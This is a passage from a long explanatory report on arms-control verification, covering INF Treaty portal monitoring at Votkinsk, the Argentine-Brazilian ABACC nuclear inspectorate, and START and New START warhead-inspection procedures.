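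Soviet negotiators proposed that the Americans use sensors to weigh, measure and take images of the railcars. The two sides also agreed that American inspectors could have a canister opened eight times a year and look at the missile inside. The inspectors chose which canister, so the factory could not prepare a genuine SS-25 for them. If the factory shipped 80 missiles in a year, one disguised SS-20 would have only a one-in-ten chance of being opened. The openings could deter regular cheating, but the Americans needed an image of every missile to catch a single case.

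The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, but it opened a plant to Soviet inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. The plant was in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The inspectors could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a cargo of the agreed minimum size, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, according to the Federation of American Scientists account of the first year. These inspections were probably less useful to Moscow than the American ones were to Washington, since nobody at Magna was making a lookalike.

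The first teams, 24 Americans and 21 Soviet citizens plus their commanders, arrived on 2 July 1988. They watched the exits and patrolled the fence, but could not enter the plant. This protected the factory's missile-building methods but let the Americans see how often new SS-25s left for the Soviet forces.

Each host country built permanent housing for the other's inspectors, and the inspecting country paid for it. At West Jordan, near Magna, the Soviet inspectors chose a $1.6 million complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. Phyllis Sanders, their nurse from 1991, recalled that they had to ask permission a full day before going out, were often refused, and always had an escort. Like the others, she worked 12-hour shifts watching the traffic.

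### The railcar that left without an X-ray

CargoScan, an American X-ray system large enough for a railcar, was supposed to detect the 20-centimetre difference. A cable would pull the car through, and the image would show the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Installing the system took far longer than opening the portal. Soviet engineers had to put up the building, the Americans had to ship and test the equipment, and Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and how the Americans would use it.

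In December 1989 the two governments signed a Memorandum of Agreement that settled the procedures in detail. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials raised new questions about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The tape probably concerned them because the Americans would still have an image of a modern Soviet intercontinental missile after the railcar had gone.

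On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had his inspectors measure it by hand and then asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a heated building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed the problem.

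The first railcar stood there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that it would leave at once. Peterson protested that they were denying his government a treaty right. He had photographs taken, and the Soviet side opened the canister at his request. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, two more railcars left the same day after being measured by hand but not X-rayed. Lifflander (2015), who calls the episode the "Votkinsk missile crisis", says that the first car contained an intercontinental missile. The dispute was therefore about whether the Americans could use their X-ray machine, and they could still check at least one of the three missiles by having its canister opened.

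James Baker, the American secretary of state, complained to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. It reported that the Americans were also unhappy about missiles that had turned up under East German control. American officials feared that conservative critics would use the two episodes against the new arms treaties that both governments hoped to sign that year.

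The two sides sent small delegations to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the procedures with the people who ran the site. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure. By the end of March the system was scanning railcars, about 21 months after the inspectors first arrived.

Technicians settled this dispute quickly because both governments wanted it settled. Their negotiators for the next treaty, on long-range weapons, were watching Votkinsk closely in 1990, so each government had a reason to show that inspection could work. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly concludes from the INF Treaty and two other treaties that success in resolving complaints depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether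 the parties still see arms control as a way to protect themselves.

### What the inspectors achieved

By the middle of 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to an On-Site Inspection Agency brochure. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear warheads, which could be removed and used elsewhere, so its inspectors did not have to track them. Inspectors began counting warheads at missile bases only under the START treaties.

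The brochure counts almost 500 American inspections. A page from the Federation of American Scientists gives 452, along with 270 foreign teams that Americans escorted at American sites. Both figures date from before the inspections ended and leave out the permanent monitoring at the factory gates. Either total is far more than the seven visits the two governments could not agree on in 1963. The agency had expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for the inspections.

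Inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving six successor states with sites open to inspection. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, had a less active role.

### A treaty without inspectors

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty came into force, but the ban had no end date. From then on, each side had to rely on national technical means such as satellites, which the treaty forbade either party to interfere with. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count ten such clauses in their dataset, all in bilateral treaties.

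In 2014 the American government, relying on intelligence, publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed fixed-launcher tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so by his account Russia had developed a banned missile through tests that looked lawful when taken separately. Russia replied that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply. In December 2018 it refused to let the Americans inspect one, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reported.

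The old inspections might not have settled the matter even if they had continued. They covered specified sites, while the evidence in this case came from flight tests. The Votkinsk inspectors could tell two ballistic missiles apart by the length of a stage, but a cruise missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, and inspectors could at best estimate it from measurements. They could still have established which missiles stood at a listed base and given both governments a signed record. Neither government had such a record in 2018, and other countries had to choose between an American accusation based largely on secret evidence and a Russian denial.

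The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

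## ABACC: Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, 1980 to 2026

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992, far longer than the thirteen years that inspection rights lasted under the INF Treaty. They work through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), the only nuclear inspectorate that belongs to two countries. Before they created it, both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret and refused to join the NPT, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

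### A dispute over dams

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil quarrelled mainly about water. Brazil and Paraguay were planning the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, and Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for Corpus, a planned dam downstream. The two countries' nuclear engineers got on better. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history drawn from Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, describes Brazilian visits to Argentina's Atucha nuclear power station in 1973 and 1974. The station's director, Jorge Cosentino, told his visitors that cooperation would help both programmes and counter foreign accusations that the two countries were seeking a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister also saw the advantages, but President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the minister's memorandum that any nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had resolved their pending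 issues, including Itaipu.

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dispute on 19 October 1979 by agreeing on water levels and limits for the dams. The next year the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Jorge Rafael Videla and João Figueiredo, signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) notes that neither country gave up a possible path to nuclear weapons, but the agreement led to informal meetings between their technical experts.

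Each side had some reason to be suspicious. In 1981 a secret study for Brazil's National Security Council warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil, although Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires concluded in 1982 that Argentina was not building a bomb. In 1984 a council document listed nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes, among the aims of Brazil's own secret programme.

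The Falklands War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil stayed officially neutral, but it gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. A British nuclear-powered submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano, causing almost half of Argentina's losses. After the war, both countries rewrote their military doctrines to prepare for threats from outside South America rather than from each other.

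Dunlap quotes a description of the two countries as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", which limits how much ABACC's example can prove about mutual inspection. Their worst dispute had ended twelve years before they created the agency, so its inspectors never had to keep the peace between governments that expected to fight. The American and Soviet inspections of 1988 are a better precedent for governments in that position.

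### Engineers before presidents

Argentina returned to elected civilian government in 1983 under Raúl Alfonsín, and Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985 under José Sarney. In November 1985 the two presidents met at Iguaçu, on their border, and set up a joint nuclear commission. A technical working group began meeting monthly, alternating between the two countries, to design a common system of nuclear accounts. The presidents visited the formerly secret enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987 and at Iperó in Brazil in 1988.

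The presidents' visits showed that each government would admit what it had built and let the other in, but a president on a tour cannot tell how much uranium a plant has enriched. The monthly meetings probably mattered more to the later inspections, because the people who attended them had to agree on how to count the same material. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, recalled that the negotiators in 1990 already knew each other from a training course.

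Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director at ABACC whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014, considered it unusual that engineers and technicians came to trust each other before their political leaders did. Two rivals whose specialists have never worked together would have to build that trust first. Even with earlier contacts between their specialists, Argentina and Brazil took almost six years to get from the Iguaçu declaration to an inspection agreement.

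### The plan they dropped in 1990

By then foreign and local officials had proposed several ways to inspect the two programmes.

| Design | Who proposed it | Who would inspect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional agency, "SUDATOM" | West Germany in 1974, Argentina in 1986 | A body modelled on Euratom and open to other Latin American countries | Brazil was unconvinced in 1974, and in 1990 both countries were wary of a single regional body |
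| Direct mutual inspection | US congressman Paul Findley in 1977, Argentina in 1985 | Each country's own nuclear authorities | The working plan until late 1990 |
| Joint bilateral agency | Presidents Collor and Menem in 1990 | Inspectors lent by both countries to a joint secretariat | Became ABACC |

The proposals also served other purposes. West Germany was about to sell Brazil eight reactors, and a regional inspectorate would have made the sale look safer. Findley wanted both countries to renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's plants on site, without having to join the NPT. Argentina's foreign ministry liked his idea because it might reduce foreign pressure, particularly from Canada, a major nuclear partner. Brazilian officials dismissed it as the initiative of a private citizen. When Alfonsín's government proposed bilateral controls in 1985, the Brazilian ambassador Rubens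 Barbosa suspected they would legitimise Argentina's programme. Sarney, who had to be careful with his armed forces, left the decision to his successor.

In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime into a shaft in the Amazon that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. He and the Argentine president, Carlos Menem, had experts drafting a Common System of Accounting and Control, a single set of rules for both countries' nuclear material. The experts assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other's plants. In November the presidents surprised them by announcing that a new joint body would run the system.

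The negotiators came to worry about what would happen if an inspector found something wrong. Suppose a Brazilian official at an Argentine plant could not find a container listed in the records. Under the original plan, he would report to his own government, which would then have to accuse Argentina or keep quiet about possible evidence of a bomb programme. If he reported to a joint agency instead, Argentine and Brazilian officers could look for the container together before either government took a position. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared the agency to cotton packed between two crystals to keep them from breaking each other. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, the agency would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors Brazil suspected of industrial espionage.

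Argentina and Brazil considered pure mutual inspection and decided it was too dangerous. They kept the foreign inspectors but did not let the inspectors' governments control the findings. This made a false alarm less dangerous, but it also let the two countries settle a real violation quietly, and an outsider could not tell whether they had.

Menem and Collor signed the agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, and it came into force on 12 December. Both countries promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, because nobody could distinguish the technology from that of a bomb.

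### Borrowed inspectors

A four-member commission governs ABACC. Each country appoints two members, so neither can outvote the other. In 2022 each had appointed one diplomat and one nuclear official. At the secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, six Argentine and six Brazilian officers do the daily work, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). An Argentine and a Brazilian swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary each year. Other Argentine-Brazilian pairs run the inspections, accounts, planning and technical equipment. The two governments pay equal shares of a budget that Dunlap puts at about $5 million a year, a figure from 2018. The American inspection agency had expected to spend more than twenty times as much each year on the INF Treaty.

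ABACC can be this small because it has no laboratories and employs no full-time inspectors. It draws inspectors from a list, which at the end of 2024 had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines who worked in their own countries' nuclear sectors. The secretariat called in 55 of them that year. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, a principle Luers calls "neighbour-watching neighbour" in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*.

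During a mission the inspectors answer to ABACC's secretary and may not take instructions from any government. Their nationality still matters, because an Argentine has more reason than a Brazilian to notice that Brazil is hiding something. The inspectors also understand the plants they visit, according to Fernández Moreno, who told Dunlap that IAEA inspectors, by contrast, may have to examine technology they do not know in detail.

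The inspectors' knowledge also makes them a greater risk to the host. A Brazilian centrifuge engineer would learn more from an hour in an Argentine enrichment plant than a general inspector would, and would return to work on Brazil's centrifuges the following week. Argentina has to rely on limiting the engineer's access and on its own ability to inspect Brazil's plants in return.

### From the ledger to the laboratory

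An inspection begins with the accounts, as at a Euratom plant. According to NTI, each country sends ABACC regular reports on its stocks of nuclear material, the changes in them and the resulting balance. ABACC processed 579 of these reports in 2024.

Suppose ABACC sends an Argentine engineer to check the enriched uranium at a Brazilian plant. She first compares the reports ABACC has received with the plant's operating records. Then, in the storage area, she counts the cylinders, reads their numbers and checks that the seals from the previous visit are intact. She weighs some of the cylinders and holds a radiation detector against them to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside.

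Weighing a cylinder would not be enough to show how much uranium-235 it holds. A cylinder might contain 2,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, with a declared enrichment of 4%. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the compound by weight, so the cylinder should contain 2,000 × 0.676 × 0.04, or about 54 kg of uranium-235. If the real enrichment were 3.8%, the weight would be the same, but 2.7 kg of uranium-235 would be missing. Ten such cylinders would be short 27 kg in total. Safeguards inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb.

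A portable detector may not pick up such a small difference, so the engineer also takes samples for a laboratory. Until recently, this meant filling a small container with uranium hexafluoride, which is corrosive and hard to transport. ABACC developed a method that absorbs the gas in alumina pellets, where it turns into a more stable solid. Inspectors first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024.

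ABACC uses existing laboratories in Argentina and Brazil, and may send samples from one country to a laboratory in the other. This prevents the host from falsifying the analysis of its own samples, but requires it to trust the rival's laboratory. The laboratories take part in comparison exercises organised by the IAEA and in an American testing programme. These can expose a laboratory that measures badly, but would not catch one that measured well and falsified the result for a single sample.

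The engineer then returns to ABACC's headquarters in Rio and writes her report. The secretariat evaluates it and sends its conclusion to the inspected country's national authority. If the country's explanations do not satisfy ABACC, it can order a special inspection, which may include places that inspectors do not normally visit.

### Thirty years of counting

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
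| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 70 | 61 | not given |
| Inspector-days | 889 | 543 on inspections, 1,222 of availability | not given |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |

Dunlap gives the figures for 2020, and ABACC published those for 2025 on its website. The number of inspections hardly changed between those years. Inspector-days are harder to compare, because the 2024 report gives separate figures for the time spent on inspections and the time inspectors were available, and Dunlap does not say which he means. ABACC did all its planned inspections even in 2020, when the pandemic made travel difficult.

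The 2024 figures were unusually high because Brazil moved spent fuel from its Angra 2 power station into dry storage between April and September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. ABACC says this campaign raised inspection effort by 60% over 2023. Inspectors spent 387 of the 543 inspection days in Brazil, although it had half as many sites as Argentina. Argentina's inspectors therefore did most of the work that year, even though both countries had the same inspection rights.

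ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement in 2024. A clean record can mean that the inspections deter cheating, that they miss it, or that neither government wants to cheat. The last seems the most likely for Argentina and Brazil since their return to civilian rule. ABACC has shown that rivals can run inspections for more than thirty years, but it has therefore had little chance to show that it would catch a determined violator.

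### The IAEA's part

On 13 December 1991, the day after the bilateral agreement came into force, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/435, and it took effect on 4 March 1994. It covers all nuclear material in both countries, much as an NPT safeguards agreement would have. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

ABACC and the IAEA divide the work much as Euratom and the IAEA do, and each reaches its own conclusion about whether either country has diverted nuclear material. According to NTI, the IAEA would refer any violation it found to the UN Security Council. To hide a violation together, Argentina and Brazil would also have to deceive the IAEA, which neither controls.

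The IAEA's inspectors were not sure at first that ABACC could carry out technical inspections, and Marzo says it took three years to convince them. The two agencies now plan many inspections together, including some unannounced ones. They also train together. In December 2025, ABACC held a course for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA, partly at Brazil's enrichment plant in Resende (ABACC, 2025).

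ABACC and the IAEA also share much of their equipment. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, and its *Our Work* describes software it wrote for auditing plant records jointly with the IAEA. As with the cameras Euratom shares with the IAEA, one fault could mislead both agencies, so the IAEA would need to recalculate some of the balances with its own tools.

The IAEA's involvement makes it difficult to tell how much of the world's confidence in Argentina and Brazil comes from mutual inspection. The two governments never asked other countries to rely on ABACC alone. ABACC inspected on its own for about two years before the four-party agreement took effect, but both governments had already signed that agreement when the inspections began.

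Neither agency's routine inspections are designed to find a secret plant, because they start from the sites and materials the host has declared. The IAEA offers states an Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. Argentina and Brazil long declined to sign one. Some former ABACC officials argue that the protocol turns inspectors into something like intelligence agents and would damage the trust that ABACC depends on. But a government that wanted a bomb would probably build it at an undeclared site, and its neighbour's trust would then help it avoid detection. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol.

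### The screens at Resende

Brazil's commercial enrichment plant is at Resende, north-west of Rio. In 2004, before it started operating, Brazil put up panels that hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. Centrifuges are spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The Brazilian navy had developed the ones at Resende, and the government said it was protecting an industrial secret. The IAEA wanted an unobstructed view. It was also investigating Iran's enrichment programme at the time, and American critics warned that Iran would ask for any privilege Brazil obtained.

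Brazil argued that inspectors could measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant. This is a strong check on declared uranium because the two amounts have to match. But if the operator connected an undeclared cylinder of uranium behind the panels and collected the enriched uranium there, the declared amounts would still match. The operator could also rearrange the machines to enrich uranium to a higher level than the plant had declared.

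A single centrifuge raises the enrichment only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in successive stages, called a cascade. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2, the plant needs about ten stages to turn natural uranium into fuel enriched to 4%, and about 40 to reach 90%, which is suitable for bombs. An operator who wanted bomb material could lengthen the cascade, which would require new pipes between the machines. The operator could also send the 4% product through the same ten stages three more times, which would require bringing cylinders of enriched uranium back to the point where natural uranium normally enters.

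To detect either method, inspectors need to see the pipes, the valves and the places where cylinders are attached. They do not need to see the centrifuges, because a specialist could infer a good deal about how well they work from their length and diameter. IAEA inspectors visited Resende in October 2004, and by the end of November they had agreed in outline with Brazil to see more of the pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed behind their panels. ABACC's history of its work records the approval of an inspection scheme for the plant, which opened in 2006.

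The compromise depends on when inspectors arrive as well as what they can see, because an operator who knows when they are coming can put the pipes back. Enrichment plants therefore need inspections that the operator cannot predict. In 2024 ABACC made 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil.

Brazil's dispute over Resende was with the IAEA, not Argentina. ABACC's founders had hoped ABACC would keep such disputes away from the two governments, but it could not settle this one for Brazil. Argentina's acceptance of Brazilian secrecy did not satisfy the IAEA, which had to consider every other country that might want to put up screens.

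### Fuel that goes to sea

Brazil's navy has been working on a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979. It would carry ordinary torpedoes, so it would not be a nuclear weapon, but its reactor would contain enriched uranium that inspectors could not reach for months at a time. A government could divert uranium and claim that the missing material was in a submarine.

Most IAEA safeguards agreements allow a state to withdraw material from safeguards while using it for a non-explosive military purpose. The four-party agreement is stricter. Under Article 13, a state that wants to use safeguarded material for propulsion must inform ABACC and make clear that this use does not conflict with its other promises. It must then agree with the IAEA on special procedures, which apply only while the material is in use for propulsion. The article does not specify these procedures.

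Brazil and the IAEA have not yet agreed on them. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) is an interview with Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, the head of the navy's nuclear programme. As its title indicates, he will not give up the submarine or yield to pressure to reveal its details. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Argentine director general, called in 2024 for strict inspection of the project.

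Inspection is easier while the fuel is on land. Inspectors can measure the uranium before it becomes fuel, count the finished fuel elements and watch workers load them into the reactor. They can count the elements again when they are removed years later. But the navy may not want inspectors to measure the elements closely, because the fuel's design could reveal how powerful the reactor is and how long the submarine can operate without refuelling.

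While the submarine is in service, inspectors could rely on seals and on the difficulty of removing the fuel, which takes a long stay in a dock that satellites can observe. If inspectors could confirm in port that the reactor was still closed, they would have reasonable evidence that the uranium was inside, without learning where the submarine had been. Brazil would still have to let foreigners near its most secret warship. Because ABACC takes part in safeguards, some of them could be Argentines, and Argentina has no nuclear submarine to open to Brazilians in return.

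The admiral said in March 2026 that the completion date had slipped from 2024 to 2037. Six months later, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reported another one-year delay and a navy request for an extra $194 million a year. The negotiators have less time than these dates suggest, because Article 13 also covers prototypes. At Iperó, the navy is already assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor and propulsion system, which will need fuel long before the submarine does.

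### Could other rivals copy it?

ABACC's secretaries say the agency could inspire other regions. Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto were more careful when Dunlap interviewed them. They named three conditions that had made ABACC possible. The two countries had compatible technical systems, their political and military leaders had come to trust each other, and both were willing to accept strict inspections. Peixoto thought parts of the system might work even in the Middle East, but Fernández Moreno doubted that the model would take hold outside South America.

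Peixoto's example is hard to apply where one side has nuclear weapons, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had any. Neither country may use uranium in weapons, so their inspectors can treat any unexplained loss of it as suspicious. In the Middle East, Israel has nuclear weapons and its neighbours do not, so equal inspections would require Israel to give up far more. Dunlap sees the same obstacle in Korea. South Korea's safeguards institute has had a cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006, but North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, shows no interest in a similar arrangement with the South.

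Dunlap therefore wonders whether India and Pakistan would be a better match, because both are nuclear-armed. They might manage to inspect each other's civil reactors, but unless they also opened their military plants, each could keep making weapons out of the inspectors' sight, and the inspections would ease few of the other side's fears. Dunlap thinks the two governments lack the will to submit to regular inspections.

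*Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a paper from the Brazilian foreign policy institute CEBRI, considers whether the two countries could repeat ABACC's success with lithium and niobium. It attributes ABACC's survival to its distance from the foreign ministries, the long careers of its technical staff, equal inspection and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. Mining companies compete for profits, so such a shared interest would have to be created, as it would between rival AI companies. The paper may overstate ABACC's distance from politics, since diplomats sit on its commission. Its point about interests is convincing, because Argentina and Brazil both gained when neither built a bomb, whereas one country's lithium contract may be the other's loss.

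Luers makes a more modest case for ABACC's techniques. The alumina sampling method can be useful in any country that handles uranium hexafluoride, whether or not that country trusts its neighbour. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, has already certified the method. ABACC's experience with remote monitoring and environmental samples could also help inspectors under a future disarmament treaty. These tools make inspections cheaper and less intrusive for governments that have decided to allow them.

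Dunlap points out that Argentine and Brazilian officials would have thought ABACC an illusion at the height of the dam dispute. The two countries signed the agreement creating it at Guadalajara, seventeen years after Geisel's note on his minister's memorandum. In that time they settled the dam dispute, Brazil quietly helped Argentina in a war, and both countries replaced their military governments with civilian ones.

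## Counting warheads under START and New START, 1991 to 2026

The American and Soviet presidents signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991, less than two weeks after Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement creating ABACC. START limited long-range nuclear weapons, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had looked for missiles that should no longer exist, but START let each side keep thousands of warheads, so its inspectors had to check how many there were.

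Warheads are hard to count because one missile can carry several. Each sits inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere, and a shroud usually hides the cones until the missile is in flight. A missile with three warheads looks the same from outside as one with eight, so satellites cannot count them. An expert who sees the cones can infer a good deal from their size and shape about how powerful and accurate the weapon is, so each government wanted its rival to be able to count its warheads without seeing the cones.

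### What START added

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START. Several continued practices from the INF Treaty. For example, foreign monitors still lived at missile factories, where they could confirm the number and type of missiles that came out, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 5 Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. The list of travelling inspectors grew from 200 names to 400.

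Other types of inspection were new. At exhibitions, each side displayed its missiles so that the other's inspectors could recognise them later. Mobile missiles needed a separate procedure because an exercise could disperse them across the countryside. After an exercise, the other side could randomly choose up to 40% of the bases involved and check whether the missiles had come back or the host could account for them. Inspectors could also look under a missile's shroud ten times a year, but no more than twice at any one base, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

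The two governments also exchanged data from missile tests. A missile in flight radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its engineers. START banned most encryption of these signals and required each side to give the other its recordings. With the recordings, the other side's analysts could estimate how much weight that type of missile could lift and how many warhead releases the test had simulated. Inspectors checked what individual missiles actually carried.

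START counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, and the host had to show that the missile under inspection carried no more than that number. If the number for a type was ten, a missile carrying six still counted as ten.

START expired in December 2009, and neither side had the right to inspect the other's long-range weapons for the next fourteen months. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010, came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each government now declared how many warheads every deployed missile actually carried, and the declared number had to match the inspectors' count exactly. A bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. This partly explains how the experts cited in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*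 (2026) could estimate that each side had about 1,700 deployed warheads without implying a violation.

### From the airport to the count

NTI's copy of the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* contains New START's detailed inspection rules. Suppose an American team wants to count the warheads on a Russian missile in an underground silo. The team lands at an agreed airport in civilian clothes, and at least two of its members speak Russian. Russian escorts can impound any equipment they think could serve a purpose other than inspection. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base the team will inspect.

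As under the INF Treaty, the host then has one hour to freeze movement at the site. Nobody may remove missiles, or containers large enough to hold one, from the site. Crews may not open a closed silo door or start to add or remove warheads. An hour leaves crews little time to correct a false declaration, since they would have to open the silo and take the top off the missile.

At the base, the escorts tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carries, and the inspectors then choose one missile to check. The host therefore has to commit to all its answers before it knows which one they will test, much as the prover in a cryptographic scheme commits to its data before the checker asks a question.

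At the silo, the inspectors use the host's satellite receiver to confirm that they are in the right place. They have already tested the receiver at two known points near the airport, one chosen by each side, and sealed it in a case. The reading must match the declared latitude and longitude to within 12 seconds of arc, about 370 metres from north to south. The rules allow for the possibility that a neighbouring silo could also match.

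The Russian crew opens the silo and may lift off the front section, the part of the missile that carries the warheads. The inspectors watch the rim of the silo, normally from within 50 metres. If a vehicle leaves the area, the escorts must show that it contains no warheads. A few inspectors may each look down at the top of the missile for three minutes to check that the whole front section has come off. The team then follows the front section to a building and searches the building for other warheads before the crew starts work.

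The crew removes the shroud and covers the warheads out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watch or seal the exits. The covers may be hard, soft or a combination. Inspectors can measure the hard covers in advance and look at the soft ones to see their general shape. The covers hide the warheads' design but must not make the warheads harder to count.

Each inspector may then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. If the escorts declared four warheads, the inspector should see four covered cones. Afterwards, the team checks the room and the space under the shroud, in case the crew removed a fifth warhead and hid it there.

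The inspectors do not learn whether the four cones contain real warheads. This hardly matters for enforcing a limit, because a host that passed off an empty cone as a warhead would only use up part of its own allowance. It would gain from doing the reverse, passing off a real warhead as a harmless object.

### Checking an object that is not a warhead

A front section may carry other objects, such as decoys. If the escorts say that one of these objects is not nuclear, they have to convince the inspectors. They may use a neutron detector, because plutonium constantly gives off neutrons.

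The escorts first take two readings of the natural background, at least 50 metres from the missile. If the average is B counts, the threshold is B + 4√B, rounded up. For a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10, or 140. The escorts then take two readings of the object, and if their average is at or below the threshold, the inspection report records the object as non-nuclear.

The formula sets the threshold four standard deviations above the background, so a harmless object would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. Random counts with an average of B have a variance of about B, and averaging two readings halves it. The procedure compares two such averages, so their difference has a variance of B/2 + B/2 = B and a standard deviation of √B.

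A high background makes the test less sensitive. With a background of 400 counts, the threshold is 480, so an object could add 80 counts and still pass, compared with 40 when the background is 100. The escorts therefore have to find another place if the background is above 450, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Highly enriched uranium gives off far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a warhead made only with uranium might pass even where the background is low.

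The inspectors choose which point on the object to measure, but the escorts hold the detector. They can move the object at least 50 metres from the warheads or put up shields to block the warheads' neutrons. The host can therefore prove that an object is not a warhead without letting anyone measure a real one. It can also examine and partly dismantle an American detector before allowing its use, in case it records more than it should.

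The report also records a reading that is too high. Such a reading does not establish a violation, but it gives the two governments a signed measurement to argue about.

### Fewer visits, and a number on every missile

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers in service. The other eight were Type Two, at sites, such as storage depots, that held only weapons not in service.

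| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28, of four types | 18, of two types |
| Russian sites to inspect | 70 | 35 |
| Inspections per site a year, if the other side used them all | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Number of warheads checked | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number declared for each missile |
| Foreign monitors living at missile factories | Yes | No |

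The site numbers come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the lower quota did not mean weaker inspection. During each Type One inspection, the team checked the base's declared data and looked under a shroud, tasks that had required two inspections under START. By this count, ten Type One inspections and eight single ones equal 28 under START.

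The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that opposed the treaty, replied that only two of START's main verification measures had survived relatively intact. The loss of the permanent monitors supports its case, because the Americans could no longer watch new missiles leave Votkinsk. Treating New START's 18 visits as equal to 28 is also generous to New START. A team that does two jobs in one visit collects as much information as two teams, but a government with something to hide faces ten fewer surprise visits.

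Serial numbers made up for some of this loss. The host marked every missile and heavy bomber with a permanent number, called a unique identifier, and gave the other side the full list. The same number appeared on a stored missile's launch canister, so nobody needed to open the canister to read it. Each government also notified the other when a missile moved, entered service or left service.

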